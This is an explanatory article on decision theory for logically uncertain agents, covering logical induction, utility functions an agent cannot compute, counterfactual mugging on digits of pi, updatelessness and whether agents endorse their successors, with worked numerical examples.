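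Kosoy's survey lists expected utility as a "nonproblem". She regards the theorems supporting it as evidence, not as proofs that have to be watertight. She thinks the amount of successful theory built on it, including game theory and control theory, is better evidence. She accepts that departing from the standard form is sometimes useful, but says such departures came from work on concrete problems and that mathematicians can usually restate them in terms of expected utility.

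In the theory of BRIAs, the theorem about guaranteed payoffs is a weakened argument about sure losses that applies directly to choices. The theory also handles the adversarial offer, where the agent's choice affects what the options are worth, as in the kind of case the critic had in mind. But it doesn't provide the consistency that Demski wanted. A BRIA's estimates concern only its own next reward, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of the criterion would imply anything like the coherence of a logical inductor.

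### Whether the objective picks the questions

A BRIA uses its rewards to decide which hypothesis to follow. This avoids one kind of waste in logical induction, where a trader that bets on irrelevant digits can force the reasoner to get them right. A hypothesis that predicts only irrelevant digits cannot reliably promise a BRIA more reward. But the auction runs every active hypothesis in every round before choosing a winner, so the rewards do not determine what the agent computes.

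Computing can also be one of the options. If Savage's bettor can pay 5 cents to compute the digit and answer within the same round, the combined option guarantees 95 cents, and a BRIA will learn to earn at least that much on average. If the computation takes one round and the answer comes in the next, the criterion gives the agent no reason to compute, because computing earns nothing in the round where the agent chooses it. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that a different form of auction could optimise across several decisions, but they don't develop the idea.

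For optimal estimators, someone else fixes the rule that draws questions at random, and the squared error treats a question the same whether or not the safety of a bridge depends on the answer. A designer could make important questions more frequent, but she would have to know in advance which ones they were. Demski's self-made puzzles are deliberately even less tied to any particular objective. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will face can't rank puzzles by their usefulness, so he thinks it should practise widely.

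Only Kosoy's agent with a computer chooses its questions to serve its objective. Running a program is one of its actions, and it compares P₁ with P₂ at night because that will help it open the lock. But low regret is measured over the agent's whole life, so an agent can waste many nights on useless programs and still meet the bound, as long as they are a small enough share of all its nights. To decide whether P₂ is worth running tonight, it would again need to estimate what the run is likely to show and how much that would improve its next reply.

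## Objectives that the reasoner cannot fully evaluate

When Kosoy's agent opens the lock, it can tell from the reward that it has succeeded. The value formula also requires the agent to assign a utility to the outcome of each action it compares. The agent can't do this for some objectives, because no finite stretch of history may be enough to settle how well it has done, or because the utility function may be the output of a program that takes too long to run. The agent can then be as uncertain about what it values as Savage's bettor is about her digit.

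### A button with no deadline

In 2020 Demski argued against a view he called reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical description, and utility is a function of worlds that a program can compute. Because a world's description may be infinitely long, the program only has to approximate its utility. Given a world written as an infinite string of bits and any margin of error, the program must stop and output a number within that margin of the true utility.

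In Demski's example, an agent gets 10 for pushing a button on any day it likes and −10 if it never does. The string for a world has a 1 on the day of the push and 0 everywhere else. No program can compute this utility:

1. Give the program the string of endless zeros and a margin of 1. It has to stop with an output between −11 and −9. By then it has read only finitely many bits, say the first thousand.
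2. Now give it the string whose only 1 is on day 1,001. The first thousand bits are the same, so it stops at the same point with the same output.
3. The true utility of this second world is 10, so the output is wrong by at least 19.

Adding a leading bit that records whether the agent ever pushes the button doesn't help much, because the string "yes" followed by endless zeros then wouldn't describe any world.

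However, a computable utility function can still favour an endless utopia over every utopia that ends. It can assign 1 − 1/2ᵀ to a utopia that lasts T days and 1 to an endless one. After 20 days of utopia, a program can already compute the utility to within a millionth. This is a counterexample to a claim made by a participant in the discussion. He imagined utopias that each last until some program halts, and claimed that no computable utility function could favour every world where the program runs forever. Computability does rule out a jump in utility, such as the gap of 20 between pushing the button extremely late and never pushing it.

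Kosoy finds objectives with jumps strange and poorly motivated. She points out that an agent with such an objective may have no best policy. Suppose a push on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, which is 9 on day 1, 9.5 on day 2 and 9.9 on day 10. Pushing later is always better, but an agent that never pushes gets −10. Demski would settle for a policy with a limited loss. He wants the theory to cover all preferences that nobody can exploit, because a narrower theory might exclude some that people have. He suspects this breadth will eventually help with guarantees about learning, but says he has done nothing to confirm it.

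### Averaging over the ways a proposition could be true

Demski's alternative, which has no function on worlds, starts from a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. The framework assigns both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, such as "the city opens the bridge". It doesn't need worlds, which would be propositions that settle every detail, because a person can always add more detail to what she is considering.

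The desirabilities must obey an averaging rule. For any propositions E and A,

U(E) = [ P(E and A) · U(E and A) + P(E and not A) · U(E and not A) ] / P(E).

For example, let E be "the city opens the bridge", with probability 0.4. Let A be the claim that a long stress calculation, which nobody has run, would give a result below the safety limit. Whether A is true is a matter of logic, and the engineer gives it a credence of 0.9 whether or not the bridge opens.

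| Way for E to be true | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opens and the stress is below the limit | 0.36 | 20 |
| The bridge opens and the stress is not below the limit | 0.04 | −60 |

The desirability of opening the bridge is (0.36 × 20 − 0.04 × 60)/0.4, or 12. The −60 is also an average, which might combine a three-in-four chance of closure for repairs, at −20, with a one-in-four chance of collapse, at −180. The engineer could divide these cases further, and no final list has to exist.

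Thinking can change the average even when she observes nothing new and the detailed cases are as good or bad as before. If a rough check lowers her credence in A to 0.7, the desirability of opening the bridge becomes 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60, or −4, so opening it is now a bad idea. The value formula also applies, with desirabilities in place of expected utilities. If keeping the bridge closed has a desirability of 0, running the full calculation before the rough check gives 0.9 × 20, or 18, instead of 12, so the calculation is worth up to 6.

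On the reductive view, the utilities of worlds come first and the averages follow from them. Here neither side of the equation defines the other, and the agent only has to evaluate propositions it can think about. Some of these propositions concern the agent itself, such as "The engineer spends an hour on the stress calculation", and they have desirabilities like any others. Savage's framework, by contrast, separates the agent's acts from the state of the world. It also requires the agent to rank acts it considers absurd, such as one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

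In the button example, pushing is worth 10 and never pushing is worth −10. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/4 to pushing on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. The desirability of its prospects is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. If it waits, its credence that it will ever push falls to 1/3 after one day, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three, and the desirability falls to −3.3, −6 and −7.8. Pushing immediately is worth 10, so the agent does that, without having to examine an endless string.

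Demski concedes that this leaves the original puzzle, the procrastination paradox, unsolved. An agent that is certain it will push the button tomorrow loses nothing by waiting today. If it is certain of this every day, it never pushes the button. To avoid this, it would have to find out whether its own program ever pushes the button, which can be a very hard logical question.

The averaging rule is also too strict for a bounded reasoner, for the same reason that the probability axioms are. Demski would therefore replace it with a version of logical induction in which traders buy and sell shares in the agent's utility alongside tickets on statements. They can bet on what the utility will be if the agent takes a given action. The shares pay out when the agent receives rewards. If no rewards ever arrive, the shares still have a price, as collector's items do, and the traders still move it toward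 consistency with the other prices.

### What the framework leaves out

Kosoy's main objection is that the framework is only a hint of a theory. Nobody has specified the language in which the agent forms its propositions, or how it should revise their desirabilities after an observation. Without theorems about both, the framework gives little guidance on what to do. Demski expects logical induction to fill the gap, but Kosoy doesn't think he has shown that it can.

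She also doubts that averages stay manageable when the utility function is uncomputable. Suppose someone writes a random program by tossing coins, and a machine pushes the button on day n if that program halts after n steps. Anyone can quickly simulate this for any finite number of days. But the probability that the machine ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute.

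A logical inductor could still assign a probability to an eventual push and revise it every day. That probability would end up too high, however, because non-dogmatism requires the inductor to keep some credence that a program will halt even if it never does. The agent could use this estimate, but further thought would never fully correct it.

The two also disagree about why people's values are hard to write down. Demski thinks that reconciling, say, an economist's view of the world with a hippie's takes philosophical work that may never end. If so, no one could ever state the result as a function of a fixed set of things, much as a logical inductor never finishes revising its credences. Kosoy replies that people's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. In her view, how they change is a fact about people that has to be learned and can't be derived from principles of rationality.

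### Utility that depends on which computations run

Kosoy does accept one of Demski's complaints. A utility function defined on particles needs a built-in way to recognise people or beauty, and the agent has to rewrite it whenever its theory of physics changes. She still uses a utility function, but in infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she and Alexander Appel proposed in 2021, it depends on which computations the universe runs and on their results. A person's experience is one such computation, regardless of what matter carries it out.

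In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy explains that the infra-Bayesian approach is meant for learning when one cannot assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent that is part of the universe can never assume this, because it is too small to hold a full description of the universe. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions and picks the action whose worst expected utility across the set is highest. If the distributions give a claim probabilities from 0.4 to 0.7, a bet that wins 10 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false has a worst expected value of −2, so the agent turns it down.

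Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, presents a revised version and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. In this version, the universe has run a computation if every list of results compatible with the physical history gives the same answer for that computation. Suppose computations X and Y each answer yes or no, which makes four conceivable lists of results. If a machine prints "yes" for X and nothing that ever happens depends on Y, two lists are compatible with the physical history, "yes, yes" and "yes, no". The universe has therefore run X but not Y, because the two lists differ only on Y. By this standard the universe runs 7 × 9 when somebody enters it in a calculator, works it out mentally, or even lays out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

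The formalism also restricts what the agent may believe about computations that the universe never runs. If nothing in the universe depends on a result, a hypothesis has to allow every compatible result and cannot favour one over another. The agent can still give each possible value of a digit of pi a credence of one in ten when it bets on that digit, because a bookie has to compute the digit to settle the bet, so the universe runs the computation. The restriction applies only to digits that nobody ever computes, and no bet on those digits can pay out.

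The 2021 version required that running more computations never make things worse. Kosoy illustrated this with an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Seeing neither must be the worst outcome and seeing both the best, whatever the rooms are like. For a selfish agent, this means that nothing is worse than death and an extra copy of itself is never bad, yet people can easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

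The 2025 revision drops the requirement by changing how the agent infers which computations run. The old rule always left open the possibility that the universe runs every computation. Roughly, the new rule starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few as the agent's beliefs allow. The agent can therefore believe that a computation is not running, and can prefer that it not run. One drawback is that an agent with no idea how computation relates to physics becomes confident that the two are unconnected, instead of ruling nothing out, as it would under the old rule.

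Under the new version, an agent may decline to run a computation because the computation itself would be harmful. Suppose it needs to predict how a person would react to something dreadful. By the theory's definition, a detailed simulation would make that experience happen. Ogren explains that such an agent would use rough reasoning to narrow down the answer and stop short of the full simulation. The cost term in the value formula then has to include the harm of the computation as well as the computer time.

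This caution may make it harder for the agent to learn. The theory still has no account of learning, and nobody has defined regret for agents of this kind, which Ogren regards as the largest remaining gap. Kosoy has sketched an agent that learns about computable mathematics in a training phase, but the sketch assumes that the agent can ignore the side effects of its computations. Ogren suggests that the agent might have to not care what it runs on one trusted computer. That would let it learn, but would exempt some of the computations it was supposed to care about.

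### A utility function that a program would output

Other objectives have a definite answer that would take too long to compute. Christiano described one in 2012, called indirect normativity. A designer who cannot write down what people value instead specifies a process for working it out, such as simulating a person who has as much time and computing power as she wants. The agent's utility function is whatever this process would output. The question-answer counterfactual interval proposal, formalized in 2023, has a similar aim. It defines the objective by the answer a researcher would have given, within a fixed interval, if she had received a different question.

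The agent assigns probabilities to the process's possible outputs without running it, as it could for any other slow program. An action's expected utility is then an average over both the utility functions the process might output and the action's possible outcomes.

Such an agent has to divide its effort between learning what it values and how to get it. Suppose it can build either a library or a garden, and the process would output one of two utility functions, L or G. L assigns 10 to a library that stands, 0 to one that collapses and 4 to a garden. G assigns 10 to a garden and 0 to any library. The site has an even chance of bearing a library's weight. The agent could study the process until it knows which function comes out, survey the site, or do both. The table shows the expected utility before subtracting anything for the effort of studying or surveying.

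| Credence in L | Build now | After studying the process | After surveying the site | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

With a credence of 0.5 in L, the survey alone is worth nothing, because the agent would build the garden whatever it found. It should study its values first and survey the site only if it finds that L is true. With a credence of 0.9, the survey alone is worth 2.2 and studying its values alone only 0.9, so the survey should usually come first. An agent that is fairly sure of its aim can therefore work on the means without ever becoming certain of the aim. If it could also buy a plot suited to either building, it might not need to study its values yet.

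An unlikely but very large output can dominate an action's expected utility. A credence of one in a million that the process would assign a billion to some action adds 1,000 to that action's expected utility, far more than any number in the table. A designer can avoid this by limiting the output to between 0 and 1.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent gets no feedback. Unlike Savage's bettor, who eventually learns whether she named the right digit, the library builder never sees the output of the process, so a mistaken credence about it may never show up as a loss. Logical induction helps little, because its guarantees hold only in the long run and the agent has to act long before anyone computes the output.

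Another objection is that the simulated person might make a mistake early in her thinking or slowly lose her mind, and her output would still be the agent's utility function by definition. A designer can try to make the process more reliable, for instance by simulating several people who check one another. But the designer can't run the process to see the result, so, like the agent, she has only credences about a computation that nobody will finish.

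### Taking five dollars instead of ten

All these approaches let the objective direct the reasoning, even when the agent is unsure of the objective. In 2026 a researcher working on logical induction suggested the reverse, that an agent's character and preferences can come from its inductive biases, the rules about which beliefs it explores first. The researcher counts the order of the traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm as one of these biases. This order is a free choice that affects early prices. The order in which an agent considers hypotheses would then be its preferences, and it would not need a separate utility function.

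The evidence for this comes from the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that wants money can take $5 or $10 and has to work out what would follow from each choice. The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* describes how this can go wrong. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger amount, so it infers that under this supposition $5 must be more than $10. It therefore takes the $5.

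*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a version with a logical inductor. The utility is the amount taken divided by 10, so it is 0.5 for $5 and 1 for $10. The agent takes the $5 if the inductor's expected utility is higher given that choice, and the $10 otherwise. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It uses conditional bets, which are void if their condition is false, to hold the expectation at about 0.5 for taking $5 and about 0 for taking $10, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about $5 were accurate and its bets about $10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The agent therefore takes $5 forever, even though its credences come from a genuine logical inductor.

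Occasional random actions would cost the trader money and teach this agent to take the $10. But Garrabrant points out that one random action can be disastrous, and that an action taken at random may have different effects from the same action taken deliberately. For example, suppose the utility is (x + 100p)/1000, where x is the amount taken and p is the inductor's credence that the agent will take $5. Reliably taking $5 yields about 0.105, while reliably taking $10 yields only about 0.010. But the agent learns to take $10, because p is already fixed when it experiments and $10 therefore always looks better by 0.005.

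The 2026 proposal treats the original example as a matter of taste. The agent has a strong preference for $5, and the utility function that ranks $10 higher doesn't fit its behaviour. Anyone who wants an agent that takes the $10 can reorder the traders. A reviewer worried that this view recognises only the preferences that show in an agent's actions. The researcher replied that if preferences are a concept for predicting actions, there are no other preferences. If taking $5 caused errors in the inductor's predictions, some wealthy trader would push the other way and might eventually win.

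One way to test this reading is to correct the agent's beliefs and see whether the choice survives. Someone who prefers tea to coffee still orders tea after learning exactly how the coffee tastes. Garrabrant's agent would switch to $10 as soon as its expectation for $10 rose above 0.5, and the true value is 1. It takes the $5 because it is wrong about the alternative. A participant in the discussion of Garrabrant's post describes a repair of just this kind. If the inductor respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to whatever has already been proved, the agent takes the $10. The rule for choosing stays the same, and only the credences change. (The repair doesn't help in problems where no such proof is available, which are the ones Garrabrant had in mind.)

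The reply about prediction errors also fails to defend the reading. The inductor makes no prediction errors about the $10 because the agent never takes it. A trader who knew the true value could not profit from it, since its bets would also be void. In Garrabrant's construction, the wrong expectation lasts forever, so the absence of errors is not evidence that the agent is getting what it wants.

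Also, the order of the traders affects the agent's choice only through a rule that compares expected utilities, and that rule already contains a utility function. An agent that picked the action with the lowest expected utility could use the same ordered list of traders and behave quite differently. So the example shows only that an order can distort how an agent pursues an objective, which is not enough to support the proposal.

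The idea is more plausible in another case the researcher describes, a predictor whose beliefs about its own actions cause those actions. It takes whichever of the $5 and the $10 it expects to take, so neither prediction is a mistake. The order of the traders may decide which prediction it makes, and no utility function is involved. Calling that order a preference is reasonable, at least for an observer who wants to predict what the system will do.

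Even there, the order gives little help with deciding what to compute. An inductor has to keep running the traders at the bottom of its list, as the researcher acknowledges, so putting them last saves no effort. And if an agent's preferences are just the order in which it considers things, it cannot consider them in the wrong order. Suppose a bettor has $1,000 on one digit of pi and spends her only hour working on a different digit. On this view she prefers the other digit, but by the value formula she has wasted the hour.

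## When working something out makes the reasoner worse off

A bettor who computes the wrong digit wastes an hour, but some computations do more harm. Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility, holds only if nobody else reacts to what the agent would do with the information. When somebody does react, a computation can lower expected utility even if it takes no time. When it does, the agent does better not to compute the fact, or to compute it and not act on it.

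### Paying because the digit might have been even

Suppose a very reliable predictor looks up a remote digit of pi. If the digit is odd, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been odd. The agent knows these rules, and will have computed the digit for itself before it has to answer. This bet comes from *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009), which replaces the coin toss in an older puzzle, counterfactual mugging, with a digit of pi. (In Nesov's version the agent pays on an even digit, which makes no difference.)

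Before anyone computes the digit, the agent gives odd and even a credence of 0.5 each.

| Agent | Result if the digit is even | Result if the digit is odd | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on the digit, so refuses to pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Keeps its earlier policy of paying | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |

The agent that updates sees that the digit is odd and that paying would lose it $100, so it refuses. Because the predictor foresees this, the agent would have received nothing for an even digit either. By the agent's earlier credences, computing the digit and reacting to it has a value of −$4,950. Paying is the better policy unless the agent's earlier credence that the digit is odd was above 10,000/10,100, or about 99%.

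The agent in the second row is updateless, meaning that it follows the policy that looked best from an earlier state of knowledge, whatever it has learned since. It can compute the digit safely because it pays anyway. The other agent is worse off because it lets its action depend on the digit. Refusing to compute the digit would not help it, since the predictor's request already reveals that the digit is odd.

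Good's theorem rests on two assumptions. The one about credences holds here, because the agent expects no net change in them, but the other, that computing affects only what the agent knows, fails. Good's proof takes each possible result separately and lets the agent choose the best action after it. In this bet, what the agent receives after "even" depends on what it would do after "odd". The proof therefore includes the $100 the agent saves by refusing after "odd" but leaves out the $10,000 it loses after "even" as a result.

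One objection to paying is that the agent gives up real money for the sake of a mathematically impossible world. Nesov suggests treating the position of the digit as the random part of the problem. If the predictor made the same offer on 1,000 remote digits, about half would be even, so an agent that always paid would receive about $5 million and pay about $50,000. This calculation doesn't involve an impossible world, but the hard case is a single offer on a digit that is in fact odd.

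It is also unclear what the predictor is predicting. Suppose the digit is even. Just running the agent's program won't show what the agent would do with an odd digit, because the program will compute the digit and get an even one. Nesov's predictor instead finds the part of the program that tests the digit, replaces its output with "odd", and runs the rest. A participant in the discussion asked how this would work if the bet were on whether 1 is even. He concluded that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if a logical fact were different, so the result depends on the predictor's design. (There is an objective answer to what the program would do if its input said that the digit was odd, since one can run it on that input.) Nesov replied that the two bets differ only in degree. The program uses knowledge of a remote digit in one place, while knowledge that 1 is odd affects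 nearly everything it does.

### A guess that the agent can work out

In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem known as agent simulates predictor. *Example decision theory problem* (2011) describes it as a problem in which agents with more computing power sometimes do worse. The agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box that holds $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

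In Drescher's version, the predictor is the weaker reasoner. It can't simulate the agent in detail, but it understands in general terms how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has. The agent can simulate the predictor completely. Once the agent works out the predictor's guess, it treats the contents of the closed box as settled. Taking both boxes then gives $1,000 more whatever the guess was, so it takes both. The predictor expects this, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

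An agent that could not simulate the predictor would know only that the predictor's guesses are reliable. It would expect to find $1,000,000 if it took the closed box alone and $1,000 if it took both, so it would take the closed box and get the million. Being able to work out the guess therefore costs the stronger agent $999,000. Good's theorem fails again because the predictor reacts to the computation, filling the box or leaving it empty depending on whether the agent would work out the guess and use it.

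Computing power is only part of the explanation. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two cases in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs, one using Peano arithmetic and the other ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic never proves a falsehood about numbers. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then a proof that some action yields $1,000,000, and so on down, and acts on the first proof it finds.

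- In one case the agent uses ZFC with a limit on the length of proofs, and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic with no limit. The agent can prove that the predictor will expect it to take one box exactly if it does take one box. It finds no proof that it can get $1,001,000, but it does prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It takes one box and gets the million.
- In the other case they swap methods. The agent can now follow the predictor's search step by step and prove what it will return. Whichever way the search comes out, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields the higher amount, and takes both. The predictor proves this in advance and leaves the box empty.

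The successful agent has a reason to trust the predictor's reasoning, while the other agent can only reproduce it. A comment on the post argues that the other agent may even be right to take both boxes, because its axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The comment still calls it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing, and never proves that it would yield a million.

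A predictor can also harm an agent by telling it the prediction. Suppose an agent would pay a fee if a reliable predictor announced that the agent would pay, and would refuse if the predictor announced that the agent would refuse. Either announcement would come true, so the predictor can decide what the agent does by choosing which one to make. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a way for a powerful predictor to control an agent that reacts to predictions it is told.

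### The case for keeping the earlier credences

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (Slepnev, 2012) argues for paying when the digit is odd, without requiring anyone to care about impossible worlds.

1. An agent has to write a program that will face the bet in its place. The agent can't compute the digit, but the program will have time to. Any gains or losses go to the agent.
2. The only thing about the program that matters is whether it pays when the predictor asks.
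3. Writing a program that pays therefore amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.
4. An agent with a credence of about one half in each should accept this bet.

An agent that would refuse to pay in person should therefore write a successor that pays, and would rewrite its own program the same way beforehand if it could. Slepnev infers that any agent that bets on digits of pi and is consistent over time seems to need a fixed set of starting credences about mathematics, which it must follow forever. He finds this startling. The agent may later see the digit as plainly as it sees that 2 + 2 = 4, and it would still have to honour bargains that would benefit it only if the digit were different.

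One participant in the discussion thought the parallel with a coin fails here. Updateless theories usually assume a fixed collection of possible worlds, and observing a coin only tells the agent which of them it is in. Computing a digit tells the agent something about the collection itself, such as that no world in it has an even digit there. The agent then has grounds to re-evaluate its whole policy, and the participant leaned towards refusing to pay. This explains why the two cases feel different, but it doesn't answer the argument about the successor, since an agent that can't yet compute the digit still has to decide how to write its successor.

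Another proposal was for the predictor to compare proof lengths. If "the digit is odd, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is odd, so the agent refuses", the predictor would count the agent as paying. This gives the predictor a definite method even when the digit is even. But if the digit has a very short proof, an agent might be unable to arrange a shorter one about its own behaviour, and would lose the reward through no fault of its own. A participant replied that such an obvious digit can't serve as a coin, because the earlier agent would already have known it and would never have agreed to pay.

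By 2017 Garrabrant regarded the general problem, logical updatelessness, as one of the central open problems in decision theory. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* he explains why it is harder than ignoring the result of a coin toss. The usual models of an updateless agent assume logical omniscience, so the agent is as capable at the start as it will ever be. It can write a table that lists an action for every possible observation, and its later selves only have to look up the right row. An agent uncertain about logic becomes more capable as it thinks. Its earliest self can't list everything it might later prove, so it has to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this to a person directing a more capable AI system.

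### Which earlier self should choose

An agent that follows a policy chosen by its earlier self needs some way to settle how early that self should be. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call the starting credences of a logically uncertain agent "terrible", because a logical inductor's early credences can be almost anything. Suppose that on its first day an inductor gives credence 0.995 to the digit being odd. Paying then has an expected value of 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100, or −$49.50, so the agent commits to refusing. An inductor that gives credence 0.1 to 2 + 2 = 5 would make the opposite mistake and commit to paying $100 if 2 + 2 is 4, in return for $10,000 if it is 5. Choosing a policy too late also fails, because an agent that already knows the digit is odd will choose to refuse.

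Demski's 2017 proposal, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses a fairly early stage of a logical inductor to choose a policy, which later stages then carry out. The policy can be a program that uses further thinking, so the agent can still benefit from computation. In agent simulates predictor, the early inductor can't yet work out the predictor's guess, which keeps it from taking the guess as given and choosing both boxes. It can still believe that agents who take one box find it full, so it chooses a policy of taking one box. Demski notes that the method chooses programs more or less blindly, and that it would be better if good policies had some understandable structure. The proposal also leaves open how early the choosing stage should be.

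*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues more broadly that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complicated surroundings. Being updateless is exactly what an agent needs if it only wants to maximise expected utility by some fixed starting credences. But if those credences are badly wrong, the agent may never let later evidence correct its policy. Updateless agents may also fail to coordinate. For example, two agents that each expect the other to back down may both commit to standing firm, and neither will change course on learning that the other has done the same.

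Open-minded updatelessness, a compromise that researchers developed in posts from 2023 onwards, lets an agent change some of its starting credences without fully updating on everything it learns. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short entry, defines the idea and motivates it with the claim that a strictly updateless agent in some senses doesn't learn. An open-minded agent still needs a rule for telling which changes to accept. If it treats the discovery that the digit is odd as a correction to a bad starting credence, it will refuse to pay after all.

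### What the predictor holds fixed

Part of the answer is that an agent can safely react to any fact that the predictor holds fixed when it considers what the agent would have done. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, written after a discussion with Demski, illustrates this with two bits that match with probability 0.75, whichever value the first takes. If the second bit is 0, the agent is asked to pay $1. If it is 1, the agent receives $2, provided it would have paid had the bit been 0. The agent may look at the first bit beforehand.

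Suppose the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An agent that always pays expects to gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1, or 50 cents. If it sees that the first bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1, or $1.25. If it sees a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1, or −25 cents, so it should refuse. Looking at the bit therefore raises its expected gain to half of $1.25, or 62.5 cents.

This works only if the predictor holds the first bit fixed. Suppose instead that whenever it imagines the second bit as 0, it also imagines the first as 0. An agent that refuses to pay when it sees that the first bit is 0 never receives the $2, but it still pays $1 when the real bits are 1 and 0. It expects to lose 12.5 cents, while an agent that always pays still expects to gain 50 cents. The post proves a version of Good's theorem for such cases, with policies in place of actions. It shows that information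 about anything the predictor holds fixed never has negative value. The agent should therefore update on all such facts first, then choose a policy for the rest.

Demski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a biased coin. A predictor asks the agent for $10 on heads and would have given it $100 on tails if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. The agent first watches some practice tosses. If the prediction is about what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if its probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and treat the coin as fair. Their principle is that an updateless agent acts as though it had updated unless it has a good reason not to. They hope that a similar principle for logical facts would stop a terrible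 starting point from doing much damage.

The principle is hard to apply to digits of pi because there is no clean account of what a predictor changes when it imagines a different digit. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers two inductors in a case where the true digit is the one that earns a reward. Most of the influential traders in the first compute pi by disguised methods that the predictor fails to alter, while those in the second use methods that it finds and alters. When the predictor imagines the unfavourable digit, the first inductor still expects the favourable one and would pay, so it gets the reward. The second believes the altered digit and would refuse, so it gets nothing. The two differ only in how they carry out their calculations. The post concludes that the bet is unfair, and that such problems are more about control over the predictor's computation than about caring what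 happens in mathematically impossible worlds.

That conclusion weakens the case for paying on the digit, but it has less force against the agent-simulates-predictor problem, because the predictor there only has to understand how the agent makes decisions and never has to imagine that arithmetic is different.

### Agents that endorse their successors

Slepnev's argument depends on an agent that wants its successor to decide as it would. Demski and colleagues set out to prove when this happens. In their terms, an agent trusts a later self if it would not choose to modify that self given the chance, and a property tiles if agents that have it have no motive to remove it.

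Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem is about an agent that picks its whole policy at once. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. If payoffs depend only on behaviour, the two policies do equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this unsatisfying because one enormous calculation settles everything in advance, which leaves no later reasoning for the agent to trust.

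A more realistic agent chooses each response separately, still using its starting credences. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it believes that its other self will probably press red, it presses red too. Demski and colleagues assume that such coordination failures don't occur and that each self-modification changes only one later response. Under these assumptions, they show that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, even though it knows only the rule its later selves will use to choose, not the actions they will take.

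The theorem still requires the agent to know, or overestimate, how good its best later action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. A reasoner that is uncertain about logic can't generally do this. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and say a realistic theorem would have to deal with logical uncertainty directly.

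A policy assigns an action to each possible observation, so it needs a definition of what counts as one. A coin toss adds one fact to what the agent knows, but an hour of thinking may shift thousands of credences. Demski and colleagues therefore propose that a policy should assign an action to each complete state of the agent's credences. In a logical inductor, however, a sentence that lists all of today's credences is far longer than any sentence to which the inductor assigns a credence today, so the inductor has no probability for the state it will be in. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished modification, Bayesian Logical Induction, extends the credences to such long sentences so that each change looks like an ordinary Bayesian update. The agent also needs sensible credences about what would follow from each response it might give. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would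 provide these credences, but they haven't proved it.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, aims to remove the assumption about chess moves. According to its abstract, the agent can misjudge the value of its later choices as long as its average error goes to zero as it learns, and every use of omniscience in the original proof reduces to a single condition on the inductor. The work is unreviewed, and the remaining difficulty is whether an inductor meets that condition.

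Demski has become more open to agents that refuse to pay. *Coherent Care* argues that a way of making decisions should be judged by how well it does when put into a problem, and that updateless agents do best by this standard on a wide range of problems. But someone has to supply their starting credences, including which mathematical truths they should already know, and Demski considers this a real drawback. He also suggests that an agent may care about results only in the actual world. It would then treat how the coin lands as part of what it values, and could decline the bet without being in conflict with itself. He says he has not worked out the details.

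Demski's current research is on agents that update rather than updateless agents. The page *Abram Demski* on the website of MATS, a research training programme, describes a project that models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another. The aim is to determine when the first should trust the second.

### How much one result reveals about another

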